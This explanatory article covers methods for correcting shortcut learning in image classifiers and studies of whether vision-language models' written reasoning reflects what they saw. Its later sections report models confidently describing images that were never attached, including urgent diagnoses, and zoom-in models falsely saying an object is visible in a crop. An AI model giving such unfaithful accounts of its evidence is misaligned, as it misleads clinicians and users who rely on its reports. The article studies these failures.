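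Wang and Lu also built a correction called Evidence Reset. One small network chooses a layer for each image, and another fills in the values at the cue's location from the surrounding ones. Averaged over the two classifiers, accuracy on the worst subgroup rose from 75.8% to 93.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 77.3% on UrbanCars. Using the best single layer for every image reached 91.4% and 73.9%, so most of the gain didn't depend on choosing a layer for each image. The small networks also learn from the correct labels, so some of the improvement may come from extra training rather than from removing the cue. Evidence Reset needs a mask of the cue in every new image, so someone must already know what the shortcut is and where it appears.

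### The same computation, judged differently

Proving which pixels determine a network's answer and tracing the circuit that detects them may not show whether the network has learned a shortcut, because that depends on its task. Suppose the pixels show a chest tube. Relying on them is a shortcut if the network is supposed to diagnose a collapsed lung, but correct if it is supposed to check whether the patient has a chest tube. The pixels, the proof and the circuit could be identical for both tasks.

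A verifier can only prove a property that people have specified. "The label stays the same when the tube disappears" is a sensible requirement for the diagnostic network but not for the other network. Even for diagnosis, the requirement isn't obviously right, because a tube is real evidence that a doctor has already found a collapsed lung. A hospital looking for untreated patients should reject that evidence, but one sorting old records might accept it.

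## Does a classifier need to be told where to look?

Images and class labels alone can't determine which features a classifier ought to use. That also requires either an assumption in the training method or further information from people. This information can be locations, such as boxes around objects, but researchers have also used records of which hospital an image came from and people's judgements of altered pictures. Even methods described as needing no guidance usually rely on some.

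### Two explanations for the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that a pooled collection of labelled images can't reveal which features are stable, meaning that they predict the label in the same way wherever the images come from. Their example uses digits with two possible shapes, two possible colours and two possible labels. Out of 10,000 pictures, the counts would be:

| | Colour matches the label | Colour doesn't match |
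|---|---|---|
| Shape matches the label | 6,375 | 1,125 |
| Shape doesn't match | 2,125 | 375 |

Colour therefore matches the label 85% of the time and shape 75% of the time. Suppose half of the pictures came from each of two sources. At least two different processes could have produced these counts:

- Shape is stable. The label follows the shape 75% of the time at both sources, while colour matches the label 80% of the time at one source and 90% at the other.
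- Colour is stable. The label follows the colour 85% of the time at both sources, while shape matches the label 80% of the time at one source and 70% at the other.

Shape and colour both match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of the pooled pictures in each case, and the other three combinations of match and mismatch are also equally common in the two cases. A training program that receives only the pooled pictures and labels therefore cannot tell the cases apart. The general theorem is that, for any data of this kind and under mild conditions, another process could have produced the same images and labels while making one of the shortcuts a stable feature.

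Lin and colleagues trained networks on both versions and tested them on data from a third source, where the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Training method | Told the source of each picture? | Accuracy when shape is stable | Accuracy when colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
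| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

LfF and EIIL both start with a network that they assume relies on the shortcut. LfF then focuses on the pictures this network gets wrong, while EIIL uses the network to group pictures by their likely source. For EIIL, the assumption is correct when shape is stable, because colour, the stronger feature, is then the shortcut. When colour is stable, the same assumption leads EIIL to discard colour, which is the right feature to use.

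The theorem doesn't show that training on labels alone always fails. Ordinary training did well when colour was stable, because the stronger feature happened to be the right one. But the developer could not have learned this from the data.

### What a second source adds

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features that let one final classifier work as well as possible at every source. Lin and colleagues penalise the amount by which the loss would fall if each source had its own final classifier. In the version where shape is stable, a network that uses only shape should be 75% confident at both sources, so its penalty is zero. A network that uses only colour should be 80% confident at one source and 90% at the other. If it has to use 85% at both, its average loss rises by about 0.01.

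This penalty is small compared with the advantage of using colour, which lowers the ordinary loss from 0.56 to 0.42. Training would have to multiply the penalty by about 14 before the shape network became the better choice.

ZIN works on data without recorded sources. It uses other information that came with the images, such as the date or place, and learns to divide the images into groups that make the penalty as large as possible. This can't work if that information is unrelated to how the shortcut varies.

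Another limitation is that source labels help only with shortcuts whose reliability varies between sources. If colour had matched the label 85% of the time at both sources, IRM would not have rejected it, even if colour were irrelevant to the task. A chest tube that predicts a collapsed lung equally well at every hospital would also pass.

### Penalising the wrong pixels

A more direct approach is to mark the pixels that shouldn't matter. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty to the training loss whenever the network is sensitive to those pixels. Let *A*ᵢ be 1 if an annotator has ruled out pixel *i* and 0 otherwise, and let *p*ₖ be the probability the network gives to class *k*. The loss for an image whose correct class is *y* is

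−log *p*ᵧ + λ Σᵢ *A*ᵢ (∂/∂*x*ᵢ Σₖ log *p*ₖ)²,

plus a standard penalty on large weights. The first term rewards right answers. The second is zero if small changes to the forbidden pixels don't affect the probabilities. The researchers chose not to reward sensitivity to the *right* pixels, because a network that is confident for good reasons may also respond very little to small changes.

One test of the method used images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. Marking the squares as forbidden raised test accuracy to about 96%, the level of a network trained without any squares.

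Another experiment used tiny images that could be classified perfectly by either of two rules, one of which used only the corner pixels. Without marked images, networks always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as forbidden in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, made networks learn the other rule. Fifty marked images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

The penalty covers only small changes, so a network can avoid it and still use the forbidden pixels. If the effect of a hospital tag levels off once the tag is bright enough, the gradient and the penalty are both zero, even though erasing the tag would change the answer.

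### Boxes and masks

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, mark the object instead of the shortcut. They compute a heatmap during training and compare it with a box around the object. Their score is

EPG = (positive heatmap values inside the box) / (all positive heatmap values),

where EPG stands for energy-based pointing game. If 6 of the 10 units of positive evidence fall inside the box, the score is 0.6. Training minimises the classification loss minus λ × EPG, so it rewards the network both for right answers and for moving its evidence into the box.

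Masks take much longer to draw than boxes, but boxes include some background. This is a problem for an older loss that rewards a heatmap for filling the whole marked area. The EPG loss lets the network use any part of the box, and Rao and colleagues found that the network's heatmaps still concentrated on the object. In their tests on two large photograph collections, guidance worked even when only 1% of the training images had boxes. It also improved accuracy on a set of bird photographs in which every waterbird in the training images had a water background, but half of those in the test images didn't.

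The bird result matters more than the heatmaps because changing the backgrounds tests the predictions directly. But neither boxes nor masks can exclude a shortcut that lies within the object, such as the traces a scanner leaves in the image of the lungs.

### Subgroup labels

Subgroup labels don't specify a location. In the earlier invented dataset of 1,000 patients, recording whether each X-ray has a hospital tag gives four groups. Two of these groups, ill patients without a tag and healthy patients with a tag, have only 25 patients each.

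Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) uses these groups to minimise the loss in the worst group instead of the average loss. A network that follows the tag has an average loss of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for one that follows the true sign of disease, so ordinary training favours the tag. But the network that follows the tag gives ill patients without tags only a 5% probability of illness, so its loss for them is −log 0.05, or 3.0. If the sign is equally reliable in all four groups, the network that follows it has a loss of 0.33 in each, so group DRO favours the sign. In practice, a large network can also memorise the 50 unusual patients, so developers limit the size of its weights and stop training early.

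Last-layer retraining takes less work. Developers take an equal number of images from each group, here 25, and retrain only the last layer on them. The tag is useless for predicting illness in this balanced set, because half of the tagged patients are ill. The method assumes that the earlier layers have already learned to detect the medical sign but the last layer gives it too little weight.

### Pictures for a person to judge

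Counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, asks people about the network's mistakes instead of about the shortcut. A counterfactual is a version of an image with just enough changed to alter the network's answer. The method has four steps:

1. An image generator makes counterfactuals for the training images.
2. A person, or a second model that acts as the teacher, decides which class each new picture belongs to.
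3. If the teacher thinks the class hasn't changed, the network must have changed its answer for a bad reason. The picture joins the training set with its original label.
4. The developers retrain the network on the enlarged set.

Suppose a network learns to recognise smiles from a watermark that is darker on smiling faces. The generator might change the network's prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" by darkening the watermark. The teacher would see that the person still isn't smiling, so the new picture would be evidence against using the watermark to detect smiles. The teacher only needs to recognise a smile and doesn't need to know about the watermark beforehand.

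### What people have to supply

| Guidance | What people supply | Must they suspect the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden pixels | The region to ignore in some images | Yes |
| Box | A rectangle around the object | No |
| Mask | An outline of the object | No |
| Subgroup labels | A yes or no for each image | Yes |
| Counterfactuals | A class for each generated picture | No |

Subgroup labels may take almost no work if the hospital already records where each image came from. If nobody records the shortcut, someone has to inspect the images. Group DRO needs labels for every training and validation image, but last-layer retraining needs them only for the balanced set. Drawing a box takes more work per image, although Rao and colleagues' results suggest that few images need one. In medicine, drawing a box may also require a radiologist, while anyone can record whether an X-ray has a tag.

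The only annotations CFKD needs are class labels, but it needs many of them. It also needs an image generator that can make convincing pictures.

### Corrections with very few counterexamples

Most corrective methods look best when the training data contain hundreds of images without the shortcut. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested them with far fewer. They used five datasets:

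- Squares: artificial pictures classified by the brightness of a small square, with background brightness as the shortcut.
- Smiling: celebrity faces, with the darkness of a watermark as the shortcut.
- Blond: celebrity faces classified by hair colour, with the person's sex as the shortcut.
- Camelyon17: tissue samples with or without breast cancer, with each hospital's colour cast as the shortcut.
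- Follicles: ovarian follicles classified by maturity, with their size as the shortcut.

The first four datasets each came in two versions, both with 800 training and 200 validation images. In one version, the shortcut matched the class in 98% of the images, which left two rare groups with eight training and two validation images each. The other version had a single rare group of that size. Follicles kept its natural imbalance, in which the smallest group made up about 8% of the 1,507 images.

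The researchers also tested P-ClArC and RR-ClArC. Both find a direction in the network's internal values that represents the shortcut, much as TCAV does for a concept. P-ClArC removes the differences between images along this direction, and RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to it. Both methods need subgroup labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy, to the nearest percent, when the researchers supplied correct labels.

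| Dataset | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 2 | 5 | 50 | 37 | 54 | 88 |
| Squares, one | 12 | 50 | 59 | 63 | 81 | 78 |
| Smiling, two | 7 | 34 | 5 | 28 | 33 | 51 |
| Smiling, one | 1 | 2 | 43 | 14 | 65 | 84 |
| Blond, two | 38 | 36 | 39 | 39 | 56 | 52 |
| Blond, one | 41 | 42 | 43 | 56 | 66 | 68 |
| Camelyon17, two | 9 | 23 | 54 | 63 | 69 | 46 |
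| Camelyon17, one | 42 | 61 | 76 | 65 | 55 | 36 |
| Follicles | 48 | 71 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Average | 22 | 36 | 48 | 48 | 61 | 63 |

The main measure was balanced accuracy, which gives the four groups equal weight. Averaged over the nine datasets, it was 64.7% without correction, 68.8% with last-layer retraining, 71.3% with Group DRO, 75.2% with P-ClArC, 78.9% with RR-ClArC and 84.1% with CFKD. CFKD scored highest on six of the nine datasets.

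CFKD's lead is less impressive than it looks. Its teacher was a network trained on a balanced version of the same data, so CFKD, unlike the other methods, had indirect access to many images that break the shortcut. The researchers intended this network to stand in for a human expert, but a person would have to judge about 4,000 pictures for each dataset of 1,000 images. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors.

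The comparison also put the two older methods at a disadvantage. The inventors of last-layer retraining recommend using images that the network hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images to keep the comparison equal. In most cases the network already classified all 32 of them correctly, so it had little left to learn from them. They applied Group DRO to finished networks, although developers normally use it from the start of training. They also corrected only one network per dataset, so small differences may be due to chance.

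CFKD failed on one version of Camelyon17, where it left balanced accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy. The researchers couldn't find out why. The generated pictures looked plausible, but the researchers lacked the expertise in tissue samples to tell whether a given change should have altered the diagnosis.

### When the subgroups are unknown

Correct subgroup labels are often unavailable, so Delzer and Bender also tried to get them with SpRAy, the program that sorts heatmaps into groups. It produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. On one version of Smiling, SpRAy put 30 images in a group that should have had ten, and only six of the 30 belonged there. On tissue samples, it sorted images by whether they had a black bar across them instead of by colour cast. On Blond, it grouped faces by background colour.

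These extra groups may have been real shortcuts that the researchers hadn't planned, so SpRAy wasn't necessarily wrong about the network. But its labels were useless for correcting the intended fault. Automatic sorting almost never worked, and the researchers had to draw most of the groups by hand on a plot of the heatmaps. They could recognise a good grouping because they had planted the shortcut themselves, but a hospital checking a classifier for an unknown fault couldn't recognise one. The copyright tag on the horse pictures was a much easier case for SpRAy because it was common and either present or absent.

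Poor labels also affected the choice among corrected networks. RR-ClArC has many settings, and the researchers chose the combination with the highest balanced accuracy on the validation images. If a rare group has only two validation images, a network that classifies half of that group correctly has a 25% chance of getting both right. Among 20 such networks, at least one would almost certainly get both right if their errors were independent. On Smiling, the researchers used SpRAy's labels and chose a network with a balanced accuracy of 57.0%. Another candidate would have about matched the 68.7% they reached with correct labels. On Follicles, the network they chose was worse than the uncorrected one.

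### Better predictions without better heatmaps

If a classifier predicts poorly at a new hospital because it looks in the wrong place, a method that improves its predictions should also improve its heatmaps. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* and found no reliable connection on real X-rays.

In one experiment, networks learned to detect pneumonia from X-rays taken either from the front or from behind. During training, 90% of the ill patients' images came from one view, and in the test images the relationship was reversed. Radiologists drew boxes around the signs of pneumonia. The overlap in the table is the area shared by the box and the brightest part of an input-gradient heatmap, divided by the area covered by either.

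| Training method | AUC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled pixels outside the box | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.21 | 0.11 |

ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal values for an X-ray and for a copy with shuffled pixels outside the box. The adversarial method trains a second network to tell the two sets of values apart and rewards the classifier when the second network fails. GradMask penalises gradients outside the box, much as Ross and colleagues do. ActDiff gave the best predictions, but its heatmaps overlapped slightly less with the boxes than the ordinary network's. GradMask had the best heatmaps, but its predictions were no better than guessing.

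A second experiment, on enlarged hearts, used X-rays from a Spanish collection and the NIH. GradMask and ActDiff improved both predictions and heatmaps, but training on shuffled images improved the predictions without improving the heatmap overlap. The best AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.93 for an ordinary network trained on data where the hospital didn't predict the disease. By contrast, heatmaps and predictions improved together in an artificial dataset with a shortcut in the corner of the picture.

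Viviano and colleagues suggest that some shortcuts may lie inside the marked area or share properties with the evidence there. For example, a difference in overall contrast between front and back views would be visible in the lungs as well as around them. The heatmaps may also be wrong, so a low overlap doesn't prove that the ActDiff network relied on the area outside the box. The overlap poorly predicted how the network would perform when the views changed.

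Guidance can also hurt performance when it isn't needed. When the view didn't predict pneumonia, the ordinary network's AUC was 0.76, while ActDiff's was 0.60. The researchers caution that their datasets were small and that the changes between training and testing were large.

### Heatmaps that were part of the training

A heatmap is weaker evidence about a network that was trained to produce better heatmaps. KC and Zhang (2021), in *Improving the trustworthiness of image classification models by utilizing bounding-box annotations*, trained a bird classifier with separate penalties on the gradients inside and outside a box. They then judged its interpretability from gradient heatmaps. The share of photographs in which the network classified the bird correctly and its heatmap produced a well-placed box rose from 23.6% to 34.3%. But the penalties acted on the same gradients that the heatmaps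 display, so the improvement may show only that training changed those gradients as intended.

In the pneumonia experiment, GradMask raised the overlap for gradient heatmaps from 0.10 to 0.17, but the overlap stayed at 0.08 for heatmaps that Viviano and colleagues made by covering parts of the X-ray. Both kinds of heatmap improved in the experiment on enlarged hearts, so training on gradients doesn't always produce such a superficial result.

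A tester therefore needs to check a guided network with a measure that training didn't target. Ross and colleagues randomised the grey squares, and Rao and colleagues put birds on new backgrounds. Such changes would expose a network that still used a tag but had learned to keep its gradients small around it.

### Guidance in the choice of model

A method can train without guidance but still use it when someone chooses the final network. In the invented hospital data, a network that relies on the tag would score better on validation images from the same hospital. To choose one that relies on the medical sign, a developer needs images from elsewhere, subgroup labels, or an opinion about which feature is medical.

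Lin and colleagues point out that one well-known method, which gives extra weight to images that an ordinary network finds difficult, uses a small validation set with subgroup labels to choose its settings. Viviano and colleagues' validation images had the same reversed relationship as their test images, so their settings were chosen with knowledge of how the data would change. A developer who didn't suspect the shortcut wouldn't have had such a validation set.

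Ross and colleagues leave this choice to a person. When nobody can mark the wrong pixels, they train a series of networks, penalizing each one for relying on the pixels that earlier ones relied on most. An expert then examines the networks and picks the one whose predictions have the best reasons behind them. On the digits with grey squares, the second network avoided the squares, but by the last round some networks had started using them again, so the expert can't simply pick the last one.

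This kind of guidance can take very little effort. In Lin and colleagues' example, a person who knows whether the label should depend on shape or colour can choose between two networks by answering one question. But she has to know which feature each network uses, which she could find out by recolouring a few digits and seeing which network changes its answers.

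## Can a vision-language model's written reasoning be trusted as an account of what it saw?

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and replies in words, so a user can ask it which part of an X-ray led to a diagnosis. The reply is easier to read than a heatmap, but it is another model output, and tests since 2025 have found that models often describe evidence they didn't receive or didn't use.

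### How a model writes its reasons

Suppose a user uploads a chest X-ray and asks whether it shows pneumonia, and why. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design of a vision-language model. A vision encoder converts patches of the image into lists of numbers, and a learned projection converts those lists into the form a language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image and the question together. It computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

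The model writes the label "pneumonia" and the reason "there is a cloudy patch in the left lung" by the same procedure, and nothing in that procedure checks the reason against the computation that produced the label. The reason may be plausible without being faithful. If the model writes the label first, the reason can't have affected it. If it writes the reason first, the words "cloudy patch" influence the label, because each word depends on the earlier ones. But a hospital tag could have made those words more probable, much as a tag can leak into the scores of a concept bottleneck. The model can also still use the whole image when it writes the label, so the label may depend on something the reason leaves out.

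### Questions about missing images

One way to test such descriptions is to leave out the image. In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford sent models 200 questions about pictures without attaching any. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several variants. On average, they responded to more than 60% of the questions with what the researchers call a mirage, an answer that neither mentions the missing image nor expresses any doubt.

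Some answers were very specific. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with details that fit that tissue. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a crowd.

GPT-5 also acted as the judge. The researchers told it to check only whether an answer expressed uncertainty or said the image was missing, so the 60% may include some guesses that didn't describe a picture. When they added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' own chat interfaces reported the missing image more often, but much of that advantage disappeared when the prompt stated that there was one attachment.

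A program may tell a model that an image is attached when the upload has failed, so a false statement of this kind is realistic. The researchers included such a statement when they asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five types of medical image, 200 times each, with no image attached. The model named diseases more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis. Some of its most common answers, such as a heart attack or melanoma, would call for urgent treatment.

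In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including the later Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. They paired each question with the right image, a wrong image of the same kind, a wrong image of another kind, and a black image. The models should have declined to answer in the last three cases, so the highest possible error rate was 75%. With an ordinary prompt, they answered when they should have declined in 57.3% to 75.0% of all cases. Even the best model answered about 76% of the questions it should have declined.

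### High scores without an image

Many of the answers models gave without images were also correct. Asadi and colleagues tested four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six standard sets of questions. On average, the models' accuracy without images was 70% to 80% of their accuracy with them.

This ratio overstates how much a model can work out from the questions alone, because it counts lucky guesses. One of the six sets consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. Tossing a coin would score about 50% on it, which is 71% of the score of a model that got 70% with images. On MicroVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 was right 44% of the time without images and 61.5% with them, also a ratio of 71%. Guessing among five options would give about 20%. Subtracting this guessing score from both figures lowers the ratio to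 57%, which is still high for questions that are supposed to require a picture.

The paper also states that every model's accuracy without images was greater than its gain from having them. Its counts for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA don't fit this claim. The model answered 32% of the questions correctly without images and 68.8% with them, so its gain of about 37 percentage points was larger than its accuracy without images.

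The researchers trained a small language model, which has 3 billion weights and can't process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a very large set of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On questions held back for testing, it beat all the leading vision-language models and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. The model had practised on questions from the same source, and their wording evidently reveals many of the answers, just as the name of the hospital revealed much of the diagnosis in the pneumonia data that Zech and colleagues studied. Its higher score therefore doesn't mean that it is better than a radiologist at diagnosis.

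The small model also wrote explanations of X-rays it had never received, and Asadi and colleagues could not distinguish some of them from the reference explanations or from those of the leading models. A convincing description of an X-ray is therefore weak evidence that a model used the image.

In a further test, GPT-5.1 answered questions from three of the sets after being told that the image was missing and that it should guess. Its accuracy fell on all three. In MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and the same in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that proceeds as if it had an image can use patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. But the instruction may also have made the model more cautious in other ways, and they tested only one model. The result also suggests that people who write such questions may miss some that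 don't need a picture, because they often look for them by asking a model to guess.

### What answering blind doesn't prove

A model that can answer without an image may still use one when it has it. A radiologist who knows that most patients in a clinic are healthy could guess "normal" without an X-ray, but she would still examine one if she had it. Asadi and colleagues' figures show that GPT-5.1 used images, since its accuracy on MicroVQA was about 18 points higher with them than without, and they do not claim that models never use images.

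How much an image helps depends on the questions. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) compared answers with and without images from five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Images raised average accuracy by 77 points on questions about scanned documents but by only one point on MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical questions. The one-point gain doesn't apply to medical images in general, because Ahmed and colleagues cut off long answers, and GPT-5.1 gained about 22 points from images on the same set in the Stanford study. GPT-5.5 contributed little to the comparison because 79% of its replies without images were empty. It is also the newest OpenAI model in these tests, so they don't show whether GPT-6 models behave the same way.

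### Probing internal states

Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for signs of mirages inside models that did have the image. They ran two models, Ovis2.5-2B and a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights, on each question with and without its image. They labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model wrote that it couldn't answer. They also reworded each question four times, keeping its meaning, and looked for cases where one wording produced a mirage-like answer and another didn't for the same image.

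They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict these labels from a network's internal values. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Probes trained on the reworded pairs, using the values passed from layer to layer, were right 65% to 75% of the time for Ovis and 57% to 72% for Qwen, depending on the set of questions. A classifier that used only the words of the answers was right 58% to 67% of the time for Ovis and 45% to 59% for Qwen. The internal values contain some information that the word-based classifier missed, but in one comparison the probe was better by barely more than one percentage point.

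Another kind of probe used the difference between the model's internal values when run with and without the image, and reached up to 97%. This result is less impressive because the labels also came from comparing those two runs.

The labels are the main weakness of the study. Two identical answers don't prove that the model ignored the image, since it might have guessed "no fracture" without the X-ray and then reached the same answer by examining it. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from the wording of the question and one in which it forms something like a false image internally. Testing this would require changing the model's internal values and seeing whether its answers changed.

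### Which region changes the answer?

*AnswerMap* (2026), a September paper with contributors from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, describes a more direct approach. Its program cuts the image into eight horizontal bands and eight vertical ones, and shows each band alone to the model with a question such as "is the truck in this band?" It ignores any text the model might write and uses only the scores *z* that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its first word:

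*p* = exp(*z*_yes) / (exp(*z*_yes) + exp(*z*_no)).

The map's value where row *i* crosses column *j* is *M*ᵢⱼ = *p*ᵢ × *p*ⱼ. If the row gets 0.9 and the column 0.8, their crossing gets 0.72. If the column gets 0.1 instead, the crossing gets 0.09. Sixteen questions are therefore enough to fill a map of 64 cells. But if the picture contains two trucks, the map may also show high values in two empty places, where one truck's row crosses the other's column.

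The map comes from different questions than the user's original one, so it doesn't show on its own what the model used to answer that question. A model that diagnosed pneumonia from a hospital tag might answer "yes" for a band containing a shadow in the lung. The paper's claim of guaranteed reliance on the image applies only to answers calculated from the map, such as an object's location, not to what the model writes.

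The better evidence comes from a deletion test like those used for ordinary heatmaps. The researchers took questions about text in photographs that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly, covered the map's eight highest cells in grey and asked the questions again. The answer changed in 53% of cases, compared with 8% when they covered eight random cells. On questions about objects and their relations, the figures were 22% and 4.5%. The random cells were also covered in grey, so the difference can't be explained by covered pictures looking strange. The model's answers to many of these questions depended on the image.

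For the other answers, the model may have relied on the wording or on another part of the picture. An older masking method, which covers one cell at a time, did almost as well in the deletion test. It scored 49% on the same model and was less than one point behind on three others, but it needed 65 questions per image instead of 16. The program needs only the probabilities of a model's first word. The researchers also ran it on a GPT-6 model through the company's ordinary interface, although they show only examples for that model.

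### When the model zooms in

Some models can crop and enlarge part of an image while they reason. Their record seems easier to check than ordinary text, because a user can see which region the model enlarged. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) secretly replaced the first enlarged crop in three such models and checked what each model wrote next. The new crop either contained the object in question or came from a random place without it.

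| Model | Object absent, but the text says it is visible | Object present, but the text says it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| PixelReasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTwI | 2.2% | 8.7% |

DeepEyes's written reasoning described the object as visible almost regardless of what the crop contained. CodeV's usually described it as not visible, although its developers had rewarded the model for enlarging the right region. Both models still had the full image, so a correct answer may have come from there rather than the crop. In that case, the model used the image but gave a false written account of where it found the evidence.

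The three original models zoomed in for more than 94% of questions, but zooming raised their accuracy by at most three points and sometimes lowered it. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training. During training, its accuracy without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3% on one test, while the share of false claims to see the object rose from 51.7% to 100%. They suggest that training had rewarded correct answers to questions that didn't require zooming, so what the model wrote about the crop didn't affect the reward.

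They therefore trained FaithTwI on questions where having the right crop made a correct answer more likely. Its accuracy on the same test was 90.1%, up from 78.5% for the model they started from. False claims also became rarer, but they were more common for crops it had chosen itself (18.2%) than for the replaced ones. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) had already found that DeepEyes often chose crops too small to be informative, while PixelReasoner chose larger ones that included a lot of irrelevant material.

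Some tests define "faithful" differently. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) marks a sentence as unfaithful if it contradicts the image on a point that matters to the question. This catches invented details, but a true sentence passes even if it had no influence on the answer.

Changing the image is a harder test of such sentences. *AnswerMap* cites a 2026 study by Shi and colleagues in which models that wrote about rechecking a figure rarely noticed that it had been swapped. It also cites a 2025 study by Ding and colleagues in which models' explanations only partly passed tests that changed the concepts mentioned in them.

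### Teaching a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to ordinary training, in two ways. The first is that ignoring the image may cost the model very little. If *A* is the answer, *Q* the question and *V* the image, the best model that ignores the image has a loss higher than the best possible model's by

*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*),

where *H* measures the uncertainty that remains about the answer. If the answer to a certain question is "no" for 95% of images, and the image always settles it, reading the image lowers the average loss by only about 0.20. The second is that ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns to decline.

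TIDE, a method published in October 2026, has two stages. The first adjusts the projection between the vision encoder and the language model so that a question matches its own image better than four other images. The second trains the language model on 3,000 questions, each shown with four inputs: the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind. The model learns to answer only when shown the right image and to decline otherwise.

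The researchers applied TIDE to ten models, training some more than once with different random settings, for a total of 15 trained versions. In a test with 1,000 new questions, the models produced mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the unsuitable inputs before training and 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

| Input | Error | Before | After |
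|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, another kind | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image | Failed to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The last row shows how often the model failed to answer when given the right image. The rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs and was highest in the runs with the fewest mirages. The 2.9% result, the best of the 15, came from a version of another model, InternVL3-8B, that failed to answer 44.3% of questions with the right image. Its accuracy with the right image fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. A hospital might accept some unnecessary refusals, since staff can read the X-ray themselves, but it is unlikely to accept that many.

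GPT-5.5 judged the responses using written captions of the images. People also labelled a sample without knowing which version had written each response. They found fewer mirages than GPT-5.5 did, but a similar improvement. By their labels, the mirage rate for one Qwen run fell from 39.4% to 11.8%.

Further experiments on the Qwen model support part of the explanation. Extra training on only the right images raised the mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. Adding questions that no image could answer, with refusals as the correct replies, still left it at 77.3%. The second stage with all four inputs lowered it to 6.1%, so the model seems to need practice with unsuitable images, not just with refusing. The mathematical argument for the first stage has less support, because the proof covers a different training loss from the one TIDE uses. When the model was trained with the loss from the proof,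 mirages stayed near their starting level.

A separate program can also block unsuitable images before the model's answer reaches the user. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a program that compared the question with the image allowed about as few mirages as TIDE and refused slightly fewer of the right images. However, the TIDE-trained model gave more correct answers (45.4% against 38.4%). Neither approach checks the reasons a model gives when it answers.

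The remaining mirages were most common for chest X-rays, where another patient's image looks much like the right one. If a clinic's software attached the wrong patient's X-ray, the model might still write a fluent report on it, and a doctor who received only the report would have no reason to suspect the mistake.
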